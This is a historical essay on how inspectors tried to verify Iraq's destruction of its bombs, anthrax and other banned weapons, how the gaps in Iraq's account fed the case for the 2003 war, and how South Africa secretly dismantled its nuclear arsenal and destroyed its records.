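
UNSCOM itself said it could not account for about 500 bombs. It did not list them, and it may have been less willing to count fragments that were only "consistent" with Iraq's figures. On either count, most of the unaccounted-for bombs were empty casings that Iraq said it had melted. The rest were biological bombs, which were more dangerous.

The total of 1,550 was also uncertain, and any bomb Iraq had left out of it would add one to the gap. UNSCOM tried to check the total by counting tail sections. Each R-400 had one, containing a parachute, so the number of tail sections would set an upper limit on how many bombs Iraq could have made. Iraq provided information on what had happened to the tail sections, but UNSCOM had not finished checking it in the field when inspections ended. Even a complete count would not have shown how many bombs held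 biological agents.

Iraq first declared 166 biological bombs. It then produced an extract from a diary recording the destruction of 157 R-400 bombs, and lowered its figure to match by cutting the number it said it had filled with aflatoxin, a poison made by a mould, from 16 to seven. The diary did not record that any of the 157 were biological, and Iraq itself described its numbers for each agent as "guesses".

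Physical evidence contradicted other parts of the account. Iraq said it had put botulinum toxin only into bombs with a protective inner coating, but inspectors found the toxin in an uncoated one. Photographs showed biological R-400s at an undeclared site in October 1991, three months after Iraq claimed to have destroyed them all. UNSCOM concluded that it could not set a reliable upper limit on the number of biological bombs.

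### Why biological weapons had no balance

A material balance needs at least one number that does not depend on the others. For missiles, the supplier provided that number. For biological weapons, UNSCOM wanted to trace how Iraq turned growth medium into agent and put the agent into bombs and warheads. If it had known the amounts at any stage, it could have checked them against the next stage, but Iraq had apparently calculated most of its figures from one another.

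Its account of anthrax shows the problem. Iraq said it had made 8,445 litres and put 4,975 litres into weapons. The second figure comes from multiplying the declared number of bombs and warheads by the amount that each could hold:

$$(50 \times 85) + (5 \times 145) = 4{,}975$$

The 3,412 litres of anthrax that Iraq said it had destroyed were roughly what remained after subtracting the amount in filled weapons and a little waste. Iraq had no record of how many bombs it had filled, so this calculation relied on a guess. A mistake about the warheads would also have changed the amount Iraq claimed to have poured away.

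Iraq had declared five anthrax warheads, but in 1998 laboratories found traces of anthrax on the remains of at least seven. Iraq then suggested that it had filled 16 warheads with anthrax and five with botulinum toxin, the reverse of what it had said before. The 11 additional anthrax warheads would have held another 1,595 litres of the agent. Iraq also changed its figures for the bombs but insisted that the totals stayed the same. It offered no documents to support the new account, which contradicted three years of statements from the people who had filled and destroyed the warheads.

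Growth medium was the most promising starting point, because foreign suppliers could confirm the largest orders. However, Iraq had left at least 600 kg of imports out of its declaration, and it had based its figures for how much medium it used on its own estimates of how much agent it made. Of the 1,500 kg it declared of peptone, an ingredient in growth medium, Iraq said it had used 45 kg and had 750 kg left. It listed the other 705 kg as lost, mostly through a theft from a school where it had stored supplies during the war. UNSCOM had reason to believe that no peptone had ever been stored at the school, and it concluded that the loss figure seemed designed to bring the balance to zero.

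UNSCOM tried to estimate what the missing medium could have produced. At least 520 kg of yeast extract was unaccounted for, enough for 26,000 litres of anthrax, or more than three times what Iraq had declared. The 26,000-litre figure assumes that Iraq kept the extract in good condition and used all of it for anthrax, and UNSCOM had no evidence that it did. The 520 kg was itself uncertain, because Iraq had opened most of the containers and some had the wrong labels.

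Counting storage tanks did not help much either. Iraq declared 47 mobile tanks for moving and storing agent, but a report from its biological weapons factory, Al-Hakam, mentioned 70. Inspectors found the remains of about 24.

When UNSCOM could not verify Iraq's claim from the numbers, it asked who had ordered the weapons and what the army had meant to do with them. Iraq regarded these questions as intrusive, but a military order for a certain number of bombs would have given UNSCOM an independent figure to compare with the factory's output. Iraq said there had been no such planning. In July 1998 a group of international experts reviewed the account at Iraq's request and could not verify any part of the balance for weapons, agents or growth medium. UNSCOM did confirm that Iraq had put anthrax and botulinum toxin into weapons and had destroyed at least some of them.

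### Who had to prove what

Iraq was in effect complaining that UNSCOM wanted it to prove a negative. No document or excavation can show that a country of that size has no hidden shells, and Iraq said the papers UNSCOM kept asking for no longer existed. For these reasons, Iraq tried in August 1998 to reverse the burden of proof.

UNSCOM replied that it was asking about past events. Iraq had bought, built, filled and destroyed weapons, and governments normally keep records of such work. UNSCOM held Iraq alone responsible for supporting the figures on both sides of the balance. It also doubted that the records were gone. According to the report that Türk and van Walsum forwarded, Iraq had repeatedly said that documents did not exist or that it could not find them, but then inspectors found them or Iraq produced them. In a 2003 briefing reproduced by Al-Bab, Blix similarly said that a country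 with such a developed administration should be able to find more documents, and that he needed credible accounts, "or the proscribed items, if they exist".

This answer is convincing for warhead production and for imports of growth medium, which some office must have recorded. It is less convincing for shells that an army may have lost. It fails for liquids that frightened officials poured away without measuring, because even an honest government would have had nothing to show. UNSCOM could not tell such a government from one that was hiding papers, and Iraq had given it good reason to suspect the latter.

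Iraq also asked UNSCOM's experts to judge whether any biological agent it might still have would be usable after so long. UNSCOM replied that it could not tell without knowing how Iraq had made and stored the agent. It added that Resolution 687 banned the weapons whatever their quality. The mustard shells had already shown that it was risky to assume old agent was harmless.

Another approach was to accept that some gaps would remain. According to the Arms Control Association, a UN-appointed panel of experts concluded in 1999 that "the bulk" of Iraq's banned programmes was gone. The panel said important questions were still open and warned that Iraq might rebuild its programmes if inspectors stayed out. On this view, continued monitoring mattered more than a perfect account of the 1991 destruction.

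UNMOVIC tried to make Iraq's task more manageable by sorting about 100 open questions into 29 groups in *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) and suggesting what Iraq could do to resolve each one. UNMOVIC believed that the Security Council had required precise tasks to protect Iraq from a "moving of the goalposts". It admitted that it was often hard to list every way Iraq could settle a question, and said that stronger monitoring might compensate where no answer was available. The document is dated 6 March 2003, and the inspectors left Iraq 12 days later.

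### The excavations of 2003

By then Iraq had started gathering evidence for a claim that could be proved, that it had destroyed its 157 biological R-400 bombs at the Al-Aziziyah firing range. Iraqi teams dug for the remains there while UNMOVIC watched. They accounted for 104 bombs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. UNSCOM had already excavated 24 at the site, which brought the total to 128. In early March a biological team returned to take more samples from the excavated bombs, according to an IAEA press statement (2003). Liquid from two of the bombs tested positive for anthrax.

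The figure of 24 is hard to square with UNSCOM's earlier statement that it had found the remains of up to 60. Adding 60 to 104 would give 164, which is seven more bombs than Iraq said it had destroyed there. The 60 was probably a high estimate based on fragments, or else the two counts overlapped. Using the lower total, the R-400 balance becomes

$$1{,}550 - (337 + 58 + 160 + 527 + 128) = 340$$

Of these 340 bombs, 308 were the empty ones Iraq said it had melted and 29 were biological. The remaining three are the difference between UNSCOM's total of 1,550 and the sum of Iraq's figures. A few weeks of digging had therefore removed most of the uncertainty about the biological bombs, provided Iraq had declared the right number. Iraq could have dug at any time in the previous decade, when it would have helped its case far more.

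After the inspectors had left, a genetic analysis showed that the anthrax from the two bombs was identical to the strain that Iraq said it had chosen for its weapons (UNMOVIC, *Fifteenth quarterly report*, 2003). UNMOVIC also tested anthrax from soil that UNSCOM had collected in 1996 at Al-Hakam, where Iraq said it had dumped its leftover agent, and found the same strain.

UNSCOM had found living anthrax spores at the dump, although Iraq said it had killed the spores before dumping them. Iraq suggested, among other explanations, that anthrax occurred naturally in the area. The genetic match makes that very unlikely and supports Iraq's basic claim that it had disposed of weapons material at the site. It does not explain why the spores were alive.

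No test could show how much anthrax had gone into the ground. A genetic test identifies a strain, and a fragment of a bomb casing identifies a bomb, but neither shows how many litres Iraq made in 1990. In early March Iraq said it would soon propose a way to measure the VX and anthrax it had destroyed, according to UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (2003). UNMOVIC's experts had already told Blix that they had little hope of measuring the quantities. A UN summary of UNMOVIC's next report, reposted by ScienceBlog, said that neither the inspections nor Iraq's documents had shortened the long list of unaccounted-for items.

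### What nobody could settle

In June 2003, after the invasion, Blix repeated his warning to the Security Council against drawing conclusions either way from the gaps in Iraq's account. He hoped investigators could now establish the truth, because they had full access to the country and witnesses no longer had to be afraid of talking (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003).

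The Iraq Survey Group could go wherever it wanted, read captured papers and question senior officials in custody. It was more confident about the destruction of Iraq's chemical stockpile than about that of its biological weapons. It judged that Iraq appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 and had probably destroyed the remaining bulk agent, but it had no evidence that could document complete destruction. UNSCOM had been unable to establish the quantities, and they remained uncertain even after the fall of the government that might have been hiding them.

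The Group did learn why part of the anthrax account had never made sense. Iraqi scientists told it that in 1991 they had dumped deactivated anthrax within sight of one of Saddam's main palaces, and that they had not told UN inspectors because they feared what would happen if the regime found out. UNSCOM had treated gaps in the anthrax account as signs that the state might be hiding something. But the scientists had hidden the dumping from the state as well as from inspectors, so no one in Baghdad could have given a full account without their help.

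The scientists' story rests on their word, like much of what Iraq had said before, but it put them at fault and they had little to gain by inventing it. If it is true, inspectors could never have accounted for all the anthrax by sampling the dump at Al-Hakam, however good their methods, because some of it was in the ground elsewhere.

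## What did the missing proof cost Iraq?

The first cost was oil revenue. Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the ban on buying Iraqi oil would end once the Security Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed, and any of the Council's five permanent members could block that agreement. The Council relied on UNSCOM for evidence. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, a chapter from the report of a British public inquiry, records the standard of proof that Butler set out in 1998. UNSCOM had to "verify positively" that Iraq no longer had the banned weapons it once held and, where Iraq had only factories that could make such weapons, verify that it was not making any.

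Cameras and regular visits could meet the second standard, but nothing could fully meet the first for weapons that Iraq had already melted or poured into the ground. Braut-Hegghammer found that as early as 1992 UN inspectors privately told Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region. The inspectors described the remaining work as essentially accounting, but the end of the embargo depended on it.

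### The price of the embargo

The Washington Institute's *Dismantling Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1997) estimated that Iraq had forgone more than $100 billion in oil revenue. That comes to about $15 billion a year from August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait and the embargo began. The figure is rough, since it covers some months before Resolution 687 existed and stops in February 1997, years before the embargo ended.

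Iraq could have recovered some of the money sooner. In April 1995 the Council offered to let it sell up to $1 billion of oil every 90 days, or about $4 billion a year, to pay for food and medicine. Saddam at first refused and demanded a complete end to sanctions.

Before the Gulf War, Iraq imported 70 per cent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on recordings of Saddam's meetings. In late 1991 Tariq Aziz told colleagues that the country was collapsing. The number of people who died because of sanctions is disputed. Iraq claimed more than a million, but the Washington Institute objected that Iraq had stopped humanitarian organisations from checking, and that some of them then repeated the government's figures. Sanctions were not the only cause of the hardship. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) points out that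 the war damaged Iraq's infrastructure far more than American officials expected.

Blix told the Council in February 2003 that if Iraq had cooperated in 1991, disarmament could have been quick and Iraq could have avoided a decade of sanctions. This assumes that the United States would have let the embargo end. By 1997 it wanted the embargo to stay until Iraq had obeyed every relevant resolution, including those that had nothing to do with weapons. It feared that the Council would never agree to reimpose the embargo if Iraq started making weapons again. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said openly that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. Ekeus, Butler's predecessor at UNSCOM, later said that, for political reasons, American leaders could not have lifted the sanctions.

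France and Russia, however, wanted to reward partial compliance, and the gaps in Iraq's account made their position harder to defend. In May 1995 Aziz told Saddam that UNSCOM's latest findings had frustrated both governments because they "saw a large gap they could not fight". If Iraq had provided full records, the United States would have had to defend the embargo on openly political grounds, and it might have done so. The missing proof therefore explains some of the lost $100 billion, but nobody can say how much.

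### How "unaccounted for" became "still held"

The missing proof also hurt Iraq because of how governments interpreted the gaps. The problem already appears in the Washington Institute's 1997 report, which states that small but significant quantities of weapons remained unaccounted for, and in the next sentence that Iraq "is believed to possess" an operational missile force, with chemical or biological warheads. Nine months later, UNSCOM had accounted for all but two of Iraq's 819 imported missiles.

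After inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, nobody was there to resolve the open items. The American and British governments used them in 2002 and 2003 to argue that Iraq was still armed. Three of the items can be traced from the inspectors' figures to the later claims.

UNSCOM could not trace nine missiles in total, the two imported ones and seven that Iraq had built itself. In September 2002 the British government stated in a dossier that Iraq had illegally kept up to 20 missiles of this type. A month later American intelligence agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment, that gaps in Iraq's accounting to UNSCOM suggested a hidden force of "up to a few dozen". The larger numbers presumably allowed for missiles that Iraq had built from missing parts or had falsely declared as fired. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq had kept any.

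The anthrax claim started from the missing yeast extract, which UNSCOM had calculated could have produced 26,000 litres. The British dossier kept fairly close to this, listing unaccounted-for growth medium and how much anthrax it could produce. But in his State of the Union address in January 2003, President George W. Bush said the UN had concluded that Saddam "had biological weapons sufficient to produce over 25,000 liters of anthrax". UNSCOM had found that Iraq had too little paperwork to account for an ingredient, and had not concluded that Iraq had the weapons.

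The third item was the air force document from 1998. Blix told the Council on 27 January 2003 that it left 6,500 chemical bombs unexplained, and that these would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. Colin Powell, Albright's successor, repeated both numbers to the Council on 5 February and correctly called the agent unaccounted for. In the same speech he put Iraq's current stockpile at 100 to 500 tons. The estimate came from the intelligence agencies, which had acknowledged in October that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile. A listener could easily have taken the missing bombs as evidence for the estimate.

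News reports also blurred the distinction. Aita (2003), in *U.N. Inspectors Present Mixed Picture of Iraqi Compliance*, a report for the US government's news service, wrote that "stockpiles" of chemical and biological weapons remained unaccounted for. The word implied that the weapons still existed, a question Blix had left open.

On 18 March 2003 Tony Blair, the British prime minister, read Parliament a list of what inspectors could not account for. He called it "palpably absurd" to claim that Saddam had unilaterally decided to destroy these weapons in the last few years. Iraq said it had destroyed them 12 years earlier, which was largely true.

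The suspicion was reasonable. Iraq had claimed that it stopped hiding things in 1991, but in March 1998 UNSCOM found documents from 1993 that showed a systematic attempt to deceive it. The Iraq Inquiry, the British public inquiry into the war, also quotes UNSCOM's complaint that incomplete declarations, secret destruction and concealment had all damaged its work. Iraq's repeated lies gave people reason to doubt it, but they did not show how many missiles it had.

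The official inquiries criticised the reasoning more than the suspicion that Iraq had weapons. In 2004 a British review led by Robin Butler, a retired civil servant unrelated to UNSCOM's chairman, found that analysts had underestimated Iraq before 1991 and then overreacted by leaning towards worst-case estimates. Those estimates tended to lose their caveats and become accepted wisdom. In 2005 a commission appointed by Bush found that American analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof, and looked for evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. The Iraq Inquiry concluded in 2016 that British officials had never properly examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons left, and that ministers had presented their judgements with unjustified certainty.

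### Resolution 1441 and Blix's reports

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. The Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, gave it a "final opportunity" to comply and threatened "serious consequences" if it did not. Iraq had to submit a new declaration and cooperate immediately, unconditionally and actively. In practice Iraq could either hand over banned weapons or provide convincing evidence that they were gone.

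Iraq submitted about 12,000 pages on 7 December. Blix told the Council that most were reprints of earlier documents and that the pages seemed to contain no new evidence on the open questions. In a 1999 paper, Iraq had acknowledged importing about 650 kg of a growth medium, enough for some 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. It now resubmitted that paper with the table listing the import removed and the pages renumbered.

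Blix judged that Iraq had done fairly well on process, meaning access and practical help, but badly on substance. By mid-February inspectors had visited more than 300 sites without notice and had almost always got in promptly. But they had also found a dozen empty chemical warheads in a fairly new bunker, which Blix said might be leftovers that Iraq had overlooked or "the tip of a submerged iceberg". RFE/RL (2003), an American-funded broadcaster, reported that US officials seized on his January briefing to support their case.

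Blix's own wording was not always neutral. In January he said there were "strong indications" that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared and had kept some after the claimed destruction date, but he said only that the anthrax "might" exist. In February he questioned Powell's use of two satellite images of a weapons depot as evidence that Iraq had cleaned it up before an inspection. He pointed out that the images were taken several weeks apart and could just as easily show routine work.

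In the same briefing, Blix said he had met a South African delegation in Baghdad. The delegation had come to explain how South Africa won the world's confidence by cooperating with inspectors for two years, and Iraq had accepted an offer of further talks with South African experts. The invasion began about five weeks after the briefing.

Iraq had given inspectors the names of 83 people who took part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991, and more names followed. Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, argued on 7 March that if Iraq knew who had taken part, it must also have records of what they destroyed. The suspicion was reasonable, though people can remember who was at a burial pit without knowing how many litres went into it. Blix also reported that Iraq's cooperation had sped up since late January, and that Iraq had begun destroying missiles that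 exceeded the permitted range. He estimated that the key remaining tasks would take months, even with full cooperation.

### Would proof have prevented the war?

The answer depends on why the United States invaded, which historians dispute. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) sorts them into two schools. The security school holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraq's suspected weapons and its links to terrorists. The hegemony school holds that the administration mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance.

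If the security school is right, proof of disarmament could have mattered a great deal. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued on the blog Duck of Minerva that the United States invaded mainly because it suspected Iraq of developing nuclear weapons and wanted to stop it. Without that suspicion, the United States might not have invaded. Britain had a further reason to care about proof, because its legal case for the invasion rested on Iraq's failure to meet its disarmament obligations.

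There is also strong evidence that proof of disarmament would not have prevented the invasion. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to support the removal of Saddam's government. In April 2002 Bush told an interviewer that he had decided Saddam had to go. *Sanctions with Inspectors* also reports that in March 2003 he said privately that American forces would enter Iraq even if Saddam left. The chapter concludes that Saddam could have done nothing to avoid the invasion. Iraqi officials thought so too. In February 2003 Husam Amin, who headed Iraq's dealings with the inspectors, told Blix that the war was "a done deal".

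The nuclear inspections come closest to testing the question. Kelley (2023), a former IAEA inspector, reports in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that by 2003 the agency had thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme of any kind. On 16 March Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, was wrong, and the invasion went ahead despite the agency's findings.

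This makes it unlikely that destruction records delivered in early 2003 would have stopped the war. Records from 1991 also could not have disproved some accusations, such as the claim in the American estimate of October 2002 that Iraq had made much of its chemical stockpile within the past year.

If Iraq had made records in 1991 and handed them over soon afterwards, UNSCOM could have closed most of its files before American policy hardened, and the governments that wanted to ease sanctions would have had a much stronger argument. In 2002 Bush and Blair would have had no long list of missing weapons to read out. They might have found other grounds for war, but Blair in particular would have had a harder time persuading Parliament. The missing proof made the war much easier to justify, though it probably did not cause the war by itself.

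### Did Saddam want Iran to stay unsure?

Early proof would have been possible only if Saddam had wanted to provide it. One popular explanation is that he did not, because he wanted his enemies to think he might still be armed. An Iraqi general called this "deterrence by doubt". In a reply to Debs and Monteiro on Duck of Minerva, David Lake argued that Saddam deliberately obscured the truth because he was addressing several audiences, including Iran and Iraq's potentially rebellious Shia majority.

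After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. This remark is the best evidence for the common claim that he pretended to have banned weapons, but it supports a narrower claim, that he feared inspectors would show Iran where Iraq was vulnerable. A ruler could refuse inspections for that reason without pretending to have anthrax.

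The rest of the evidence that Iraq was bluffing about having weapons is weaker. Iraq repeatedly said it had no banned weapons, which would be a strange thing to say if it wanted others to believe it had them. *Sanctions with Inspectors* found no new support for the bluff theory in the captured Iraqi records. In a private meeting in 1998, Saddam worried that even his own colleagues might think Iraq was hiding weapons, and assured them that it had "not even one screw".

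Braut-Hegghammer found a more direct test in records from early 2002, when Iraqi officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. The officials listed their reasons for not publishing, which were that it might break non-proliferation treaties, expose former suppliers or reveal military details about missiles. Only the missile objection concerned security, and nobody objected that publication would expose an active weapons programme.

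### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer's cheater's dilemma offers a different explanation. Each new admission proved that Iraq's previous declaration had been false, and inspectors had to wonder what else was missing. An honest confession could therefore leave Iraq less trusted, even when it had nothing left to hide.

The documents at Hussein Kamel's chicken farm are the clearest example. When Iraq handed them over, they strengthened the Western view of Iraq as a skilled deceiver that confessed only when caught. The CIA later judged in a review that the handover was a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment ended in 1995.

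The dilemma also explains why Iraq withheld evidence that would have helped it. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the CIA discovered after 2003 that Iraq had hidden records of the missile propellant it used and destroyed, because the records would have revealed that it made its own oxidiser before 1991. Iraq had lied about that production, and it withheld proof of destruction to protect the lie, not to deter Iran.

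Saddam also had trouble getting his officials to obey. By early 2003 he had ordered them to give inspectors what they wanted, and Amin spent hours pleading with his staff to comply. Some refused, and others had hidden documents at home, hoping to sell them or waiting for the government to fall. When inspectors found some 3,000 pages in a scientist's house in January 2003, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers, Blix suspected that the government was deliberately hiding papers in private homes. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests that at least some of this hiding was disobedience.

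Iraq's attempts to avoid trouble also made it look guilty. It told its officials not to mention nerve gas in any communication, because it feared that a stray remark would count as a violation. Outsiders took such orders as a sign that it was hiding nerve gas. Iraq also removed from its 2002 declaration some information it had given before, because it feared giving the United States a pretext. This may be why the table of growth medium was missing, though Braut-Hegghammer does not mention that case.

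The dilemma does not explain everything Iraq did. From 1996 onwards, UNSCOM's searches included the units that protected Saddam, and any dictator might have resisted those. The dilemma also does not fully explain why Iraq kept inspectors out for nearly four years after 1998. *Sanctions with Inspectors* explains this better by showing that Saddam had concluded sanctions would continue whatever he did. He told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

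The chapter accepts the cheater's dilemma but argues that Braut-Hegghammer blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. A confession is worth making only if the other side can promise to ease the punishment, and Iraq had little reason to believe such a promise. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained in a recorded meeting that he had given up all his weapons without receiving even a piece of bread in return. He did not mention that he had destroyed many of them in secret and had not yet told the people he expected to reward him.

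## What did South Africa destroy in secret, and which records survived?

South Africa, like Iraq, destroyed its weapons in secret. It had more time than Iraq because no army had defeated it and no UN resolution had ordered it to disarm.

South Africa's bombs were gun-type devices, the simplest kind of nuclear weapon and the kind the United States dropped on Hiroshima. In a gun-type device, propellant drives one piece of HEU down a barrel into another, and together the two pieces are large enough to explode. According to *South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (1994), a report by the Institute for Science and International Security, each device weighed about a tonne and contained about 55 kg of HEU.

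State nuclear scientists finished the first device in November 1979. They designed it for an underground test to prove South Africa could build a bomb, and it never became a weapon an aircraft could carry. Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, built five more between 1982 and 1989 at Circle, a factory hidden inside a vehicle-testing site near Pretoria. Armscor also made the highly enriched uranium core and some other parts for a seventh.

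The government never planned to use the bombs in battle, according to the officials who ran the programme. If South Africa had come under serious threat, it would have revealed them privately to Western governments in the hope that they would step in. By late 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the new president, F. W. de Klerk, wanted to end the country's isolation. In November he approved a recommendation to dismantle the arsenal.

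The written order followed on 26 February 1990. Officials were to take the devices apart, melt down the HEU and return it to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state body that had produced it. A steering committee of officials from the AEC, Armscor and the armed forces ran the work under Waldo Stumpf of the AEC. Under its instructions, reproduced on the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, the committee also had to destroy the design and manufacturing information. The government therefore meant from the start to destroy technical documents, and it finished doing so three years later.

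### Taking the bombs apart

Officials spent about five months drawing up procedures, which de Klerk approved in July 1990. Each device had two halves, both containing HEU, so the quickest way to disarm would have been to destroy one half of every device first. De Klerk chose to dismantle one whole device at a time, so South Africa had usable bombs until the last one was dismantled. Wynand Mouton, the auditor de Klerk had appointed, thought the slower method would also help the dismantling team get used to giving up the arsenal, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999).

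Armscor melted the HEU and sent it at night to the AEC's site at Pelindaba between 14 March and 6 September 1991. Armscor at first posted military guards along the road, but stopped when local people noticed them and one demanded to know what was going on. Workers then cleaned out the uranium workshop at Circle, taking down walls and breaking up the concrete floor until radioactivity fell to background levels. An Armscor official told ISIS that they wanted the room clean enough to plausibly deny that the programme had ever existed.

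The rest of the hardware lasted longer. The approved procedures sorted mechanical, electrical and explosive parts by how much they revealed about the design. Workers were to cut up and melt sensitive parts, detonate explosive ones, or reduce parts to raw materials and harmless pieces for storage. ISIS dates the start of much of this destruction to 1992. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) reports that the weapons stayed in storage at Circle until 1993, complete except for their HEU, so that South Africa could return to an active programme if it changed its mind.

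Either date contradicts de Klerk's statement to Parliament in March 1993 that South Africa had dismantled its deterrent before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. The last of the uranium also reached Pelindaba after that day, but before the safeguards agreement took effect.

If Kelley is right about the storage, the weapons would have failed the test of destruction that the IAEA's team later set. To restore the weapons, engineers would have had to cast new cores from the returned HEU and fit them, which is much less work than building new bombs. Inspectors were checking the HEU from November 1991, so South Africa would have had trouble doing this unnoticed. For more than a year, these checks were the main obstacle to restoring the weapons, and the condition of the hardware added little.

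### What the auditor checked

Mouton was a retired professor of nuclear physics who reported directly to de Klerk. According to Foreign Affairs' *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (1993), Mouton had a broad mandate to make sure that the HEU from all seven devices went back to the AEC and to confirm that Armscor had destroyed all the technology and hardware.

Kelley describes a narrower job for Mouton, who largely kept to the removal and return of the HEU and did not oversee the destruction of the other parts or the technical documents. The HEU work seems to have gone well, but Kelley calls the work on the other parts haphazard. Workers cut up the gun barrels so that nobody could use them again, but kept the pieces. They simply stored some of the heavy tungsten–copper parts. Months after the programme had officially ended, odd components were still lying around the workshops.

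Kelley was on the IAEA team that visited in 1993 and was its only regular member cleared to examine the weapon designs, so the description of the leftover parts is first-hand. The account of what Mouton did is weaker evidence, because Kelley was not there during the dismantling and wrote about it 27 years after the visits.

According to Kelley's timeline, the auditor, Mouton, declared the programme destroyed on 23 March 1993. The declaration was sound for the uranium but premature for everything else. A month later, IAEA inspectors saw destroyed and half-destroyed components, and recommended that South Africa finish destroying those that could still reveal the design, along with some photographs and drawings. South Africa was still destroying less important parts in 1994.

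Mouton was at least right to concentrate on the HEU. A gun-type bomb is fairly easy to design and build, but South Africa had needed years and an entire enrichment plant to make the material for it. An auditor with time to track only one item through the process should track the one that would be hardest to replace.

### The documents and the announcement

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 without disclosing that it had once had bombs, but its initial report to the IAEA listed a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal. Inspectors soon suspected that the metal had come from bombs, but confidentiality rules stopped them from saying so publicly. In 1992, acting on Western intelligence, they asked for and got access to an abandoned building at Pelindaba where scientists had once briefly produced a chain reaction in bomb uranium.

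On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents. According to the IAEA, they finished on 23 March, the day before de Klerk told Parliament about the bombs, but Barletta and Ellington write that officials destroyed the last policy documents on the day of the speech. Nobody has published a reliable count of the destroyed documents. An account posted under South African History Online's *The dismantlement of South Africa's nuclear weapons* (2011) estimates 12,000 but gives no source.

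De Klerk said in the speech that South Africa had destroyed all the hardware and design information. This was not quite true, since inspectors saw the remaining drawings in April. Kelley reports that staff also rewrote a number of documents to remove the secrets and keep what might be commercially useful. A drawing connected with implosion, a more advanced bomb design that South Africa had studied, turned up in a sales brochure for a milling machine that did not reveal what the drawing showed.

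South Africa had good reason to destroy the designs, because anyone who obtained them would have needed less work to build a bomb, and the IAEA did not want its own staff to learn weapon design on the job. The inspectors recommended that South Africa keep its archive records for only three more months, in case they had further questions, and then destroy those as well.

Destroying the policy papers is harder to justify on the same grounds. Minutes recording who approved the programme, and when, would hardly have helped anyone build a weapon. Without them, even the programme's starting date is uncertain. De Klerk and the IAEA said the government decided on a nuclear deterrent in 1974. Stumpf maintained that the work was officially for peaceful purposes, such as mining, until 1977, and Armscor dated the change to 1978.

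De Klerk also denied that any other country had supplied nuclear weapons technology or materials. His denial is difficult to test because his government had just shredded its files, whether or not it did so to prevent such checks. ISIS describes a long, secret collaboration with Israel on arms, but thought the available evidence argued against significant Israeli help with the bomb design. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, much of the information about this collaboration appears to be lost.

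### Why the government waited

According to ISIS, Stumpf said the government delayed revealing the arsenal because it feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq and because political strife in South Africa made an admission difficult.

South African officials plausibly feared inspections in 1991, since they were watching the confrontations in Iraq. When the IAEA's team arrived in 1993, many of its members had come straight from Iraq. Kelley recalls that the first meetings were tense because the inspectors expected lies and the South Africans expected to be treated like Iraqis, but that both sides relaxed within a day or two.

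Iraq's experience can't explain South Africa's original decision to keep quiet, though. Foreign Affairs reports that in November 1989 an expert committee advised de Klerk against publicity, partly because of the sanctions and inspections imposed on Iraq. Those inspections began only after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, so the article has probably merged two decisions. Stumpf (1995) said in a conference talk that the government decided in 1989 to make no announcement before joining the treaty, then reconsidered when it joined, so Iraq could have influenced only the later decision.

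Stumpf also argued that South Africa had no duty to disclose, because the treaty applies from the day a country joins and the IAEA's instructions covered nuclear material and facilities, not past weapons programmes. This is a fair reading of the rules. But inspectors had to look into the past, as Stumpf acknowledged, to check that South Africa's list was complete, and South Africa had not told them what most of the HEU had been for.

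The government may not always have meant to disclose the programme. "Before accession" suggests that an announcement would follow, yet nearly two years passed between accession and the speech. Several people involved in the clean-up at Circle believed the programme would never become public. By early 1993 the secret was getting hard to keep. The press had reported the stock of weapon-grade uranium and described old weapons buildings at Pelindaba, and the African National Congress (ANC), the main anti-apartheid movement, was demanding answers. De Klerk admitted in the speech that the accusations were starting to look like a campaign. No treaty required the announcement, but de Klerk made it under pressure.

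### The surviving records

The shredding in March 1993 did not destroy most of the documents that inspectors would need. The table draws mainly on the IAEA's report of September 1993, with additions from Kelley and from Barletta and Ellington.

| Record | What happened to it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon design and manufacturing information | Mostly destroyed by 23 March 1993 | How to build the devices |
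| Policy documents | Last of them destroyed on 23 or 24 March 1993 | Who decided what, and when |
| Software for weapon-testing equipment | Destroyed, according to South African officials | How the testing equipment worked |
| Operating records of the pilot enrichment plant | Survived in their thousands | How much HEU the plant could have made |
| Records of HEU moving between the AEC and Armscor | Survived | Whether all the HEU came back |
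| Dismantling records for the HEU parts | Survived | How much HEU came out of the weapons |
| "Build-history" log books | Survived | Which parts went into the finished weapons and experimental devices |
| Lists of other parts removed from the deliverable devices | Survived as brief handwritten notes | Which parts workers had removed |
| Transfers of natural and depleted uranium to the weapons programme | Never kept | How much of this metal the programme used |
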